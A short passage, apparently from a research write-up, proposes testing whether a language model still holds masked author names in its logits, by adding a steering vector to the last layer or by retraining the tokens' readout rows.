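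The two criteria should disagree most for a token masked from the start of training. Adding a fixed vector does not change the token's badly placed readout row, so steering will probably fail even if the state at the writing position identifies the token perfectly. Retraining the row could then succeed. Steering is a fairer test for ordinary names masked late in training. One could describe an author without naming them and add a vector at the last layer that raises the logits of first names in general. The vector would be built from the readout rows of names that belong to none of the authors. If the model then began its answer with the right author's name much more often than with another author's, the name was already in the logits and was only outranked by other tokens. If it wrote names at random, the next step would be to retrain the rows.
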